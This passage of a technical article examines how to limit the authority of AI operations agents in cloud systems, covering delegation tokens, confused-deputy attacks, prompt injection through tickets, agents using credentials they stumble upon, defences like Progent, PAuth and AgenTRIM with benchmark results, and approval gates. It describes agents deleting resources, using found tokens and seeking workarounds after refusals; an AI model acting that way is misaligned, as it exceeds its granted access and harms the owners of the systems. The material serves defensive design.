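Dantuluri and Sundi also built a small program that issues a narrower token at each step. They simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions and assumed that an attacker controlled the sub-agent. The sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions with a shared credential and an average of 1.5 with narrowed tokens. Both numbers follow largely from the design, since the shared credential covered everything and each token covered one small task. The experiment shows that the narrowing worked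 as intended, but a real company would find it harder to define each task exactly. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells software for controlling agents.

A token can record a chain of delegation by nesting one `act` field inside another. Under the standard, however, a service deciding on a request may consider only the token's main fields and the current agent. Earlier agents are recorded for information only, so the service cannot refuse a request because an untrustworthy agent started the chain. The authorisation server has to apply any such restriction when it issues each token.

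Cancelling an agent's permission doesn't automatically cancel the permissions of agents further down the chain either. Jones and colleagues describe an exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. If the engineer notices that the storage agent has chosen the wrong volume and cancels its permission, a sub-agent that already holds its own token can carry on until that token expires. In the standard's delegation example, that could take up to an hour. CoSAI recommends lifetimes of seconds to minutes for delegated tokens, and a revocation service that cancels everything further down the chain. Neither measure stops a deletion that the control plane has already accepted.

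Cancelling everything downstream can also cut off a sub-agent that another task is still using. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA that keeps a shared agent accessible as long as one independent chain of authorisation to it remains valid.

Limiting each agent's authority does not control what agents can do together. CoSAI warns that two agents may together perform an action that neither could perform alone. If one agent is allowed to detach volumes and another is allowed to delete detached ones, together they can delete a volume that was in use.

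### The confused deputy

The intersection rule covers work that an agent does for somebody else. An agent may also need authority of its own, for example to write to an activity log that the engineer must not edit. Mixing these two kinds of authority causes the confused deputy problem, in which somebody gets a program to do something that the program is authorised to do but they are not.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the term with a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users ran a compiler (a program that translates code) and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The company had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory, where it collected usage statistics, but that directory also held the billing records. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote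 the billing records.

The user had no permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler was supposed to write statistics under its own permission and debugging output under the user's, but it could not specify which permission applied to each write. The intersection rule would have blocked the debugging output from being written to the billing file. If applied to everything the compiler did, however, it would also have blocked the statistics, which the compiler properly wrote under its own authority.

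Hardy preferred to solve this with capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies a resource and authorises its use. The user would hand over a capability for the output file instead of its name, and nobody can hand over a capability they don't have. In the staging example, the engineer's request could include a capability for the one stuck volume. If the model then chose another volume's identifier, it couldn't act on that volume.

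An operations agent can become a confused deputy through the logs and tickets it reads. If an outsider plants an instruction in a support ticket and the agent follows it, the outsider has used the agent's authority. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a way to bypass authorisation, and cite studies in which planted text changed whether applications called other programs or disclosed data. Any monitoring data that outsiders can influence carries the same risk.

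The intersection rule gives only partial protection here. The system checks the permissions of the engineer and the agent, but not those of the ticket's author, because it treats the request as theirs. If the engineer and the agent may both delete staging volumes, a planted instruction to delete one will pass the check. An instruction to delete a production volume will fail unless both may delete those too. Dantuluri and Sundi report that their program blocks confused-deputy attacks, but they also say that a hijacked agent can still use every permission it has been granted.

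Surapani and colleagues propose that the enforcement point take into account where the text that prompted an action came from, as well as whose authority the agent holds. Zhou and Zhang state the underlying principle that information can influence a decision without granting authority. An agent may learn from a log entry which volume is stuck, but the entry should not be able to authorise a deletion. This rule is hard to enforce because a model works from the engineer's request and the log entry together, and the command it produces does not show which of them prompted it.

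### Stronger credentials within reach

None of this helps if the agent can pick up a more powerful credential. At PocketOS, the agent found its token in an unrelated file. An agent with its own limited identity could likewise use an engineer's key it found on the same laptop, and the control plane would again identify it only as the engineer.

An agent can also get credentials from sources other than files. KodeKloud warns that an agent running on a cloud server may be able to request the server's own credentials from an internal address known as the metadata service. On Kubernetes, permission to read "secrets" can expose every credential in that part of the system, including keys to the cloud account, even though it doesn't let the agent change anything. An administrator who reviews only the agent's own policy will miss these routes.

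One defence is to bind a token to its rightful holder, so that a thief who copies it cannot use it elsewhere. In Dantuluri and Sundi's tests, this worked unless the thief could also present the holder's identity. An agent running on the engineer's laptop under her user account may be able to present hers, so it is safer to run the agent somewhere that holds no other credentials. Zhou and Zhang also describe systems in which an intermediary keeps the credentials and sends approved requests itself, so the agent never has a reusable credential. In September 2026, NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines for protecting tokens from misuse.

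Workload identity removes one common reason for leaving keys in files, because the agent no longer needs a stored key of its own. A workload is a running program, and the most prominent open framework for identifying workloads is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone). SPIRE, the software that implements SPIFFE, checks the program and its environment (attestation), then issues a short-lived cryptographic identity and renews it automatically. The identity is a structured name containing the organisation's domain and a path such as "agents/roles/invoice-agent". Booth and colleagues regard SPIFFE and SPIRE as one possible way to identify agents.

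KodeKloud lists mechanisms on AWS, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud that let a program exchange proof of its identity for a temporary credential instead of using a permanent key. It also advises giving an agent on Kubernetes its own service account and never an engineer's credential file. These mechanisms identify the program that is acting but do not by themselves show which person it is acting for, so a company still needs a record of delegation.

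### What the standards bodies have agreed

On 5 February 2026, Booth and colleagues published a concept paper for a possible project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). It consists largely of questions, including how an agent can prove its authority to perform a specific action, how to handle delegation, how to issue and revoke an agent's keys, and how to tie an agent's identity to a person who approves its actions. The project would demonstrate existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, inside organisations and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

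The paper drew more than 600 responses (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026). NIST also ran a separate consultation on agent security. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that Okta, Cloudflare, Ericsson and others wanted agents to have distinct identities, limited authority and very fast revocation. Okta's support for distinct identities is unsurprising because it sells identity software, but the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, also called for them.

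In August, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) drew on the comments to argue that agents need a strong identity foundation. It described many of the current problems as ones that have troubled identity systems for decades. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October with ten principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have an accountable identity, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. Stopping a confused deputy requires several of the principles together, including delegation, least privilege and deterministic access decisions.

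CoSAI had reached much the same position in March. Its guidance requires distinct agent identities and visible delegation chains, and advises organisations to extend their existing identity systems instead of building separate ones for agents. This agreement among vendors and standards bodies makes products more likely to work together. It is not evidence that the arrangements prevent damage, because CoSAI supports its guidance with invented scenarios and has not compared organisations that follow it with those that do not.

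NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles. By mid-November, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the US government now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI) had summarised the comments and invited further feedback. NCCoE had not yet published the project description, and its planned practical guide will come after that.

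## How can an agent's access be limited to its task?

In the staging example, the engineer wanted the agent to act on one stuck volume. If the agent has its own identity, the company can write a policy for it, but somebody still has to turn the engineer's request into conditions that an enforcement point can check. This is manageable when an administrator can describe the task beforehand, but much harder when the agent has to find a fault before anyone knows which permissions the repair will need.

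### Five ways to narrow a permission

An administrator can limit a permission by action, resource, environment, argument value and time. Surapani and colleagues describe each tool call in similar terms, but also include the chain of people and agents behind it and the evidence available for an audit.

Suppose the engineer wants the agent to finish detaching the volume and keep the disk. The agent has to find the stuck volume itself, so it may list every volume. A single rule covers the change it may make:

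```
allow the storage agent to
    detach a volume                              (action)
if  the volume belongs to the online shop        (resource)
and its environment tag is "staging"             (environment)
and the request names the server "staging-1"     (argument value)
and the time is between 14:00 and 14:30 today    (time)

refuse every other change
```

At 14:10 the agent could send any of these requests:

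| Request | Volume's tag | Servers using the volume | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force volume A off staging-1 | Staging | staging-1 | Allowed, correctly |
| Force volume B off production-1 | Production | production-1 | Refused, correctly |
| Force volume C off staging-1 | Staging | staging-1 and production-1 | Allowed, wrongly |

Some cloud volumes can be attached to several servers at once, and somebody has also attached volume C to a production server to run a report. Forcibly detaching it from staging-1 could damage data that production is using. The request still meets every condition, because the tag records only the volume's intended use.

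The rule could also require that no production server uses the volume. But the cloud's policy check can test only what is in the request context, which may not include the list of servers attached to the volume. A gateway could look up that list before passing the request on. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* recommends checking every tool call against a written policy before it runs, using the identities of both the agent and the user who started the task. Keeping staging and production in separate accounts would also make it harder to set up a volume that both use.

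Rules based on tags fail if the agent can edit tags, because it could relabel a production volume as staging and then detach it. Limits on actions can leave similar gaps. A cloud may be set to delete a volume along with its server, so denying an agent `delete-volume` doesn't protect that volume if the agent can delete the server.

Argument values are the hardest to limit in advance. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, point out that an ordinary OAuth scope can permit bank transfers but can't permit only a transfer of $100 to Bob. Adding narrower scopes doesn't solve the problem, because the possible combinations of amounts and recipients are endless, and some values become known only during the task. If a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a balance, nobody knows the amount until the agent looks up the balance. The identifier of the stuck volume in the staging example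 is another such value.

### How cloud policies combine

AWS can apply several policies to one request. An identity policy, attached to a role, grants permissions. A permissions boundary caps what identity policies can grant to that role, a session policy narrows a single session, and an organisation policy (a "service control policy" in AWS) limits whole accounts. The last three grant no permissions. If a company uses all four, each has to allow the request, and an explicit denial in any of them blocks it.

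Here is how the four might combine for an agent that works on the shop's volumes:

| Policy | What it contains | Detach a staging volume | Delete a staging volume | Delete a production volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity policy | All actions on the shop's volumes | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Permissions boundary | All actions on volumes and nothing else | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Session policy | Viewing and detaching staging volumes | Allowed | Not included | Not included |
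| Organisation policy | Everything, but with a denial for deleting production volumes | Allowed | Allowed | Explicitly denied |
| Result | | Allowed | Refused | Refused |

AWS refuses to delete the staging volume only because the session policy leaves that action out. The program that starts the agent could include the action next time. The production volume has stronger protection, because no change to the other three policies would override the organisation's denial.

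Resource-based policies, which are attached to a resource such as a storage bucket rather than to a role, are an exception to the rule that every policy must allow a request. Within one account, a bucket's policy can grant access that the role's identity policy doesn't include. If it names the agent's session directly, the grant works even when the permissions boundary and the session policy omit the action. Across accounts, the bucket's policy and the agent's own policies must both allow the request. Explicit denials still apply in every case, and so do organisation policies, except in the account that manages the organisation. An administrator who wants to rule out an action should therefore deny it explicitly rather than just omit it. A resource's policy can also contain denials, as in an AWS example that denies access to everyone outside a single named account.

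In April 2026, AWS's security team advised customers to assume that an agent could use every permission it holds, at machine speed and without human judgement (AWS News, *Secure AI agent access patterns to AWS resources using Model Context Protocol*, 2026). Administrators should therefore ask how much damage they can accept from a permission, as well as what the agent needs it for.

### Can the cloud tell an agent from an engineer?

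The organisation policy in the table stops both the agent and engineers from deleting production volumes. To stop only the agent, a company would normally need to give it a separate role, but AWS now offers a partial alternative.

AWS runs several servers that offer tools to its customers' agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to AWS, its general-purpose server uses the customer's own credentials, so a request through it needs the same permissions as one the customer's engineer types. However, AWS's managed servers automatically add two labels to every request they pass on to another AWS service. AWS News' *Understanding IAM for Managed AWS MCP Servers* (2026) explains that `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` shows whether the request came through one of these servers, and `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` shows which one.

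A policy can test either label. This rule, attached to the engineer's role, refuses to delete volumes for the agent but not for the engineer:

```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "ec2:DeleteVolume",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "Bool": { "aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true" }
  }
}
```

AWS refuses the deletion if the agent requests it through the managed MCP server, because the request carries a label that triggers the denial. The denial doesn't apply if the engineer types the same deletion in a terminal, because that request has no such label. AWS's other examples include a policy that blocks every action through MCP servers and one that lets agents read storage buckets but not delete from them.

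The label shows which route a request took, but not whether an agent chose the action. The agent in the staging example uses the AWS command-line tool in a shell, so its requests would carry no label and the rule wouldn't stop them. Requests through MCP servers that a company runs itself aren't labelled automatically either. In these cases, the company can use a session tag, which a program attaches when it takes on a role. A rule can then refuse deletion to every session tagged "agent", whichever tool sends the request. This works only if the host program always attaches the tag and the agent can't get credentials that lack it.

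On Kubernetes, administrators usually grant permissions through role-based access control. A role lists actions and the kinds of resource they apply to, often within one namespace (a named division of the system), and the administrator assigns it to the agent's service account. Staging and production can have separate namespaces or, for stronger separation, separate systems. Roles can only grant permissions, so limiting an agent means checking every role assigned to it. To refuse a deletion even if a role allows it, the administrator can add an admission rule that tests the requester's name. Admission rules can also test argument values, such as how many copies of a service to run, but they don't apply to reads, so they can't stop an agent from reading secrets.

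### Permissions that expire

An agent that detaches one volume a month doesn't need permission to detach volumes all month. Under just-in-time access, it normally holds few permissions and gets more only while a task requires them. For the stuck volume, this could work as follows:

1. The agent lists the volumes with its ordinary read access and finds that volume A is stuck.
2. The host program asks an issuer (the service that hands out credentials) for permission to detach volume A from staging-1 for 15 minutes.
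3. The issuer checks the request against rules set by the volume's owner. It refuses, grants the request or passes it to a person.
4. If the answer is yes, the issuer creates a temporary credential limited to that action and that volume.
5. The credential expires after 15 minutes, or sooner if an administrator revokes it.

AWS can't recall a temporary credential it has issued. To revoke an agent's access early, an administrator adds a policy that refuses every session of the role that began before a certain time. If the agent shares an engineer's role, the policy also blocks her sessions from before that time.

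Expiry helps most with credentials that people forget. If the PocketOS token had expired after Crane finished adding a web domain, the agent could not have used the token it found. Expiry helps much less while a credential is valid, because an agent sending two commands a second can send 1,800 in 15 minutes. The credential still needs to be limited to a narrow set of actions and resources.

A grant can also stop being appropriate before it expires. Zhou and Zhang warn that an agent's delayed operation may run after the conditions under which somebody approved it have changed. If an engineer connects volume A to a production server five minutes after the issuer grants the request, the credential still works. To catch this change, an enforcement point would have to check the volume's connections again when the agent uses the credential.

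A fixed rule, a person or another model can decide whether to grant an agent extra access. According to Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, existing products grant temporary access automatically, ask for approval or refuse, depending on the requester's role or the sensitivity of the access. A fixed rule is quick and consistent but covers only the situations its author foresaw. People and models can both consider unusual requests, although how well people catch mistakes when approving requests is a separate question. A model is always available, but Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa note that attackers can subvert models used as monitors. The agent also writes the reason for its own request, so a mistaken agent may give the deciding model a persuasive but wrong explanation.

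### When nobody knows which permissions the repair will need

Suppose the shop's checkout is slow and nobody knows why. The cause could be a full disk, a wrong firewall rule or a faulty new release, and each would need a different repair. Zhou and Zhang argue that access is hard to limit because an agent often has an incomplete plan when a person delegates authority to it. Different routes to the same goal may also affect different resources, so permission for one route may not cover another.

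The simplest solution is a small set of fixed roles, such as one for reading logs and measurements and another for restarting services. Administrators can review in advance exactly what each role allows. But a role that covers every plausible repair gives the agent more access than any single fault requires, and one limited to the usual repairs will be inadequate in an unusual outage. Several research groups have therefore tried to derive an agent's permissions automatically from its task.

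*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to draft the access policy and ordinary code to enforce it. The model reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. The code checks each call against the rules that forbid calls, then against the rules that allow them, and blocks any call that matches no rule.

The model can propose a new policy as the agent learns more. It first decides whether a change may be needed without seeing the latest tool result, which could contain planted instructions. If it proposes a new policy, an SMT solver (a program that checks logical formulas) compares the policy with the old one. If A(*P*) is the set of calls that the old policy allows and A(*P*′) is the set that the new one allows, the new policy takes effect automatically only when

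A(*P*′) ⊆ A(*P*)

The model can remove permissions by itself, but it needs approval from a person or a preset rule to add them. A planted instruction could lead the model to propose a dangerous permission, but this check would stop the permission from taking effect unnoticed.

In the staging example, the first policy might let the agent detach any volume, and the model could narrow it to volume A after seeing the list. But if the model mistook a production volume for the stuck one, it could narrow the policy to that volume instead, and the solver would accept the change because it removes permissions. A rule limited to staging would prevent this. However, a volume's identifier doesn't show its environment, so the company would need either a tool that takes the environment as an argument or a separate cloud policy that checks the volume's tag.

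Sharma and colleagues try to determine the exact request a service should expect. They argue that a general limit is not enough, because a company's cap of $500 per payment doesn't entitle an agent to pay $499 when the user asked it to pay $100. In their system, PAuth, the user signs the text of the task, so the agent can't alter it. Each service then uses its own model to translate the text into a short program in a restricted language. Ordinary code extracts the expected request from this program.

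In one example, the user asks the agent to pay a quarter of a credit card balance from a bank account if the card balance exceeds $1,000. The card company reports a balance of $1,200 and signs its answer. The bank accepts a payment of $300 to the card company, but asks the user before accepting $301 or a payment to anyone else. The signature prevents the agent from inventing a balance that would justify a different amount.

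PAuth would suit the stuck volume well. The expected request would be to detach the volume that the provider lists as both "staging" and "detaching", so a production volume's identifier would not match. For the slow checkout, however, the task text doesn't describe the repair. Under PAuth, no actual value can match an expected value that depends on a model's judgement, so the user would have to approve every change that depended on the agent's diagnosis.

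### Releasing dangerous tools one step at a time

Some systems decide at each step which tools the agent may use, rather than trying to predict the whole task. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) first examines the agent's code and runs tests to establish which tools the agent really has. It labels read-only tools low-risk and tools that make lasting changes high-risk.

At each step, the agent proposes a set of tool calls. If all are low-risk, it may use any low-risk tool. If all are high-risk, it may use only the tools it proposed. If the set is mixed, the agent gets only the low-risk tools and must leave the high-risk ones for a later step. A second model must also approve every high-risk call. It receives a summary of progress but not the agent's reasoning, so that reasoning can't influence its decision.

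When an agent proposes only high-risk calls, this filter removes none of them, so protection depends on the second model. That model reads a summary based partly on the results of earlier calls, which may contain planted text. AgenTRIM's protection is therefore less certain than a fixed rule's.

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) describes a system that makes a dangerous tool available only when trusted sources have established the required facts. For example, an email agent can't see the tool for sending messages until a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. The text of an email can't establish this fact, even if it convincingly claims that the user has agreed. If no trusted step can supply a missing fact, the system keeps the tool hidden and asks for help.

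The system also prefers safer routes to the goal. It gives each route a score, and the lowest score wins:

score = cost of all steps + λ × risk of all steps

An irreversible step has a risk of 4, a reversible change 1 and a read 0. With the default λ of 2, the risk of one irreversible step adds 8 to the score. If every step adds 1 before risk is counted, the system will choose a read-only route over a route with an irreversible step if the read-only route is fewer than eight steps longer.

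This approach could prevent the mistake over volume C by hiding the tool for detaching a volume until a trusted program had confirmed that no production server was using the volume. Somebody would still have to think of that condition and write the program. Describing every tool's requirements and effects would also be a large job for a system with thousands of commands.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose a more flexible arrangement called elastic least privilege. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can temporarily gain others within an outer limit set by its owner. Each temporary permission expires and uses up part of a budget that refills over time. More powerful permissions use more of the budget, with suggested weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The agent can see these weights when it plans, so it can choose an approach that uses less of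 the budget or give up a permission early.

Some combinations of permissions are always forbidden. One suggested rule prevents an agent from doing all three of these in one session: handling untrusted input, reading sensitive data, and changing or contacting outside systems. Returning a permission doesn't help, because the agent may remember what it read. This could seriously hinder operations work. An agent that had read customers' support tickets and confidential settings to diagnose the slow checkout could not then make the repair, and a new session without that information would have to make it. The proposal allows for faults that nobody foresaw, but the agent's owner still has to set an outer limit that includes the right repair. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa present no experiment to show how well the proposal works.

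### How well do these methods work?

The experiments mostly measure whether a method stops an agent from following planted instructions. Three of them give comparable kinds of information:

| Method | Tests | Attacks or off-task calls that succeeded | Tasks completed | Legitimate work interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and ASB | AgentDojo: 39.9% without Progent, 1.0% with it; ASB: 70.3% without, 3.9% with | About as many as without protection | 6% of policy updates would have needed approval |
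| PAuth | 100 tasks, mostly adapted from AgentDojo, and 634 off-task calls | None | 71 of 100 as first worded, or 100 of 100 when fully specified, without asking the user | 29 of 100 tasks as first worded |
| Trusted facts (Iyer and Suresh Babu) | 182 invented tasks, 80 of which tempt the agent to use a dangerous tool too soon | Fell from 25% with an earlier filter to none | All at the default setting, 89% at a lower risk penalty | None at the default setting, but half of the tasks that needed a dangerous tool at the lower penalty |

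Betser and colleagues tested AgenTRIM on 97 tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, which cover banking, travel, workplace messages and office files, and on 629 versions containing attacks. They report that fewer attacks succeeded with AgenTRIM than with the benchmark's own defences, and that agents completed more tasks with it than without protection. They also claim that agents completed more tasks with AgenTRIM than with any of four newer systems, including Progent, and that few attacks succeeded. They took the results for several competing systems from other papers, so differences in how researchers ran the tests may explain part of AgenTRIM's advantage.

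Most of Progent's protection came from the first policy, which alone reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 2.5 per cent. The model wrote this policy from the user's request before seeing any untrusted text. That works when the request makes the necessary actions fairly clear, as in many of AgentDojo's tasks. The necessary actions are much less clear from a request to repair a slow checkout, so the first policy would have to be either broad or too narrow to be much use.

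The 1.0 per cent figure also comes from tests in which Progent automatically approved every proposed addition to the policy, a setting Shi and colleagues chose to represent a careless user. When a person reviewed the additions, no attacks succeeded. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent still depends on a model to filter out malicious instructions, and that people make errors when they write policies by hand. The objection about the model applies to the tests with automatic approval, in which the solver's check blocked nothing. It is weaker when a person reviews each addition, because the model can't then expand the policy alone.

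PAuth's perfect score against off-task calls depends on the assumption that the user's request is unambiguous. Sharma and colleagues rewrote vague requests to include missing names, times and amounts. Without that rewriting, the system had to ask the user about 29 of the 100 tasks. They regard these questions as correct behaviour because the requests were incomplete, but the questions would still delay an engineer dealing with an outage.

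The drop from 25 per cent to none in the table's last row follows almost directly from how Iyer and Suresh Babu built their tests. A quarter of the 80 tempting tasks contained a dangerous shortcut that the earlier filter revealed and their method hides. All seven commercial and open models they tried gave the same result, as one would expect if an agent can't call a hidden tool. When attackers could forge the trusted facts, the success rate returned to 25 per cent. Some of the facts in the tests are also surprisingly easy to establish. For example, reading a file can establish that its deletion is approved. Iyer and Suresh Babu assume that this approval comes from verified data and not from the file's text, but a company would probably want the owner to approve the deletion separately.

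None of these experiments tested an agent that runs infrastructure, and the results there would probably differ. The tested agents had separate tools for actions such as sending an email or making a payment, but many operations agents have a shell, a single tool that can read a log or destroy a database. A filter that works by tool name would have to allow both actions or block both. Rules about arguments could restrict the text of each shell command, but an agent can delete the same data with many different commands, including one that runs a script it wrote earlier. The methods would therefore work better if the company replaced the shell with small tools that each do one thing, as Google has done for many of its engineers' routine tasks.

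The tests also involve attackers or deliberately altered calls, whereas the production losses of 2025 and 2026 that made the news involved agents that made mistakes without being attacked. PAuth's test is the most relevant to such mistakes because it checks for wrong values, whatever their cause. A policy drafted by a model is less certain to help because the model may misunderstand the task in the same way as the agent.

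A test of an agent's behaviour may also miss permissions that the agent had but didn't use. Zhou and Zhang recommend measuring the unauthorised effects that remain possible as well as those that occur. Parkinson and colleagues cite a benchmark, Ajar, that measures the privilege a defence leaves open. For infrastructure, such a measure could be the number of production volumes that an agent could have deleted during a staging task, even if it deleted none.

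### What happens after a refusal

An agent whose request is refused may report the refusal, ask for permission or look for another way to finish its task. The refusal may lead it to use a more powerful tool, as temporary faults do, because both leave it with an unfinished task and an error message.

The wording of the refusal may encourage this. By default, Progent returns the reason for blocking a call, followed by "Please try other tools or arguments and continue to finish the user task". This makes sense when the agent has followed a planted instruction and should return to its real work. It could be dangerous when the agent's own reasoning has just led it to try to delete a production volume. Progent can instead be set to stop the agent or call the user, which would be safer for refused deletions.

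Other systems handle refusals differently. AgenTRIM records each rejected call in the agent's context so that the agent doesn't repeat it, but the record doesn't cover a different command with the same effect. PAuth asks the user about the specific request. Hiding a tool avoids refusals that could prompt the agent to look for a workaround, but an agent with a shell may still try to achieve the same result there.

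An agent that is denied one action can sometimes reasonably try another. If a policy forbids deleting old logs from a full disk, moving them to cheaper storage may be a better solution. The policy has to distinguish an alternative like this from another way of performing the forbidden action. To protect a production volume, an administrator would need to block direct deletion, deletion of the server it belongs to, changes to the volume's tags, and commands run inside the server that erase the volume's contents. Using separate credentials for staging and production blocks most of these routes at once.

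The company can also learn from repeated refusals, which may mean that the agent is trying to get around a limit or that its normal permissions are too narrow for its job. Under elastic least privilege, repeated requests make further access harder to get, and persistent demand prompts the owner to consider changing the agent's baseline permissions. A simpler system could pause the agent after several refusals and show an engineer the commands it had tried. The engineer could then correct the policy or stop the agent, and the limit on production would stay in place in the meantime.

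## Which commands should wait for approval, and does approval catch mistakes?

Even an agent with narrow permissions occasionally needs commands that could do serious damage if it has misunderstood the task. A company can put these commands behind an approval gate, so that a person or a separate program must allow them before they run. Every gate adds delay, and it helps only if the approver notices when something is wrong.

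### Where to put the gates

Whether a command should wait for approval depends on how quickly the company can restore the previous state, if at all (reversibility), what the command could affect if it were wrong (blast radius), and how likely it is to do something other than what the person wanted (uncertainty).

These can be combined into a rough rule. Let *p* be the chance that a command of a given type is harmful, *L* the loss if it is, *c* the share of harmful commands that the approver catches, and *W* the cost of making one command wait, including the approver's time. A gate is worth having when:

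*p* × *c* × *L* > *W*

A command that is hard to reverse or has a large blast radius has a high *L*, and an uncertain command has a high *p*. Both values have to be estimated, but rough estimates are often enough because the loss from a bad deletion can be thousands of times the loss from a bad restart.

Uncertainty often comes from details the agent had to fill in. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The deletion would have been much less uncertain if the user had given the job's identifier.

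The table applies the rule to eight typical commands:

| Command | Can the company undo it? | Blast radius | Main uncertainty | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a service's logs | Nothing to undo | None, unless the logs contain secrets | Very little | Run at once |
| Restart one of a service's ten copies | Yes, the copy comes back by itself | A tenth of the service's capacity, briefly | Very little | Run at once |
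| Add two servers | Yes, by removing them | The cost of two servers | Whether they are needed | Run at once, up to a fixed limit |
| Force a staging volume off its server | Not if this damages the data | One volume, or more if production also uses it | Whether it is the right volume, and what uses it | Run if a program has checked both, otherwise ask a person |
| Open a database to the internet | The rule, but not the exposure | All the data in the database | Whether anyone intended such a wide range of addresses | Ask a person |
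| Remove a column from a live database | Only from a backup | Every program that uses the column | Whether anything still uses it | Ask a person to approve a computed plan |
| Delete a production volume | Only from a copy | All the data on the volume | Whether anyone still needs the data | Ask two people |
| Widen the agent's own permissions | The permission, but perhaps not its use | Everything the new permission reaches | What the agent will do next | Refuse, and leave the change to an administrator |

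Changing a command's arguments can move it to another row. Restarting all ten copies at once interrupts the service for every customer, so that command should wait for approval. The gate also has to check what a command does, not just its name, as the Prisma `migrate diff` case showed. If a command runs a script, the gate needs to examine the script or treat it as dangerous.

### Forms of approval

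The simplest approval method is to prompt the user for each command. The host program holds the agent's tool call, shows it to the user and waits for a yes or no. This works with any command, but the user sees one step at a time and often can't tell what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

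An approver can instead review a computed plan, a kind of dry run. In Terraform, a widely used tool that builds infrastructure from a written description, the `terraform plan` command compares the description with the existing resources and lists what Terraform would create, change or delete. The `terraform apply` command makes the changes. When an operator applies a saved plan, Terraform rejects it if Terraform's own record of the infrastructure has changed since the plan was made. A change made directly in the cloud console doesn't alter this record, so Terraform may miss it.

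A plan shows effects that a command can hide. If a small edit to a volume's settings would force Terraform to delete the volume and create an empty one, the plan marks the volume for replacement. People also seem to examine plans more critically than commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39 per cent of Claude Code's plans and only 3 per cent of its permission requests. Unlike Terraform's plans, which are computed lists of changes, these are the agent's descriptions of what it intends to do, and a user may reject one because of its approach rather than any danger.

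Approval by a second person helps when the engineer who set the task shares the agent's mistake. If she believes a volume is unused, she will approve its deletion, but a colleague may know that the finance team still needs it. The requirement must apply to the role the agent uses, or the agent can act without the second approval, as reportedly happened at Amazon. A separate model can also review the command, though it may share the mistake too.

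Industrial control standards used in electricity grids, such as DNP3 and IEC 61850, support a two-step sequence called select-before-operate. To open a circuit breaker, the control centre first sends a "select" message that names the breaker and the operation. The device at the substation checks the message, reserves the breaker and replies. The control centre then sends "operate", and the device acts only if this message matches the selection and arrives within a set time.

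Select-before-operate protects against garbled messages and against two control centres operating the same breaker at once. It does not check whether opening the breaker is a good idea. An agent could send both the select and operate messages within a second, as models in an earlier experiment filled in a deletion tool's confirmation flag without asking the user. The sequence requires approval only if a person or a separate program has to release the operate message. The device's reply is useful to that approver because it comes from the equipment and not from the agent.

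### How products set the level of approval

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that major agent platforms now offer more than a choice between approving and rejecting. Bedrock Agents, Amazon's service for building agents, has two forms of human validation. With user confirmation, a person approves or refuses the proposed action. With return of control, the person can also change its parameters or add information before it runs. If the agent chose the wrong volume, the engineer could refuse the action under user confirmation or correct the identifier under return of control.

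Claude Code has a mode in which the user approves commands, a mode that bypasses permission checks, and an "auto mode" in between. In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those in its project without review. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools go to a reviewing model, unless a narrow rule already allows them. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if no user is present. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026. Administrators can choose a different default for their organisation or turn auto mode off.

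Users can weaken the permission mode they are in. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. In June 2026, 5 per cent of active command-line users had a rule that allowed every shell command, and another 43 per cent had rules almost as broad, such as allowing any Python program. Auto mode ignores these rules because they would let dangerous commands skip the reviewer.

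A company that wants three levels for its operations agents (read-only, review and autonomous) should therefore enforce them with the cloud's policies as well as the product's settings, so that the limits still apply if a user changes those settings. A read-only agent should have a role with only read permissions. In review mode, a gateway can hold the credential for changes and use it only after approval. An autonomous agent can have standing permission for commands like the first three in the table.

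### What must an approval cover?

An approval must be more specific than "Yes, go ahead" for an enforcement point to check it. For example, it might read, "The agent may delete volume A once before 14:30, provided that no server is using it." This specifies the command, its target, the number of executions, an expiry time and the state that the approver relied on.

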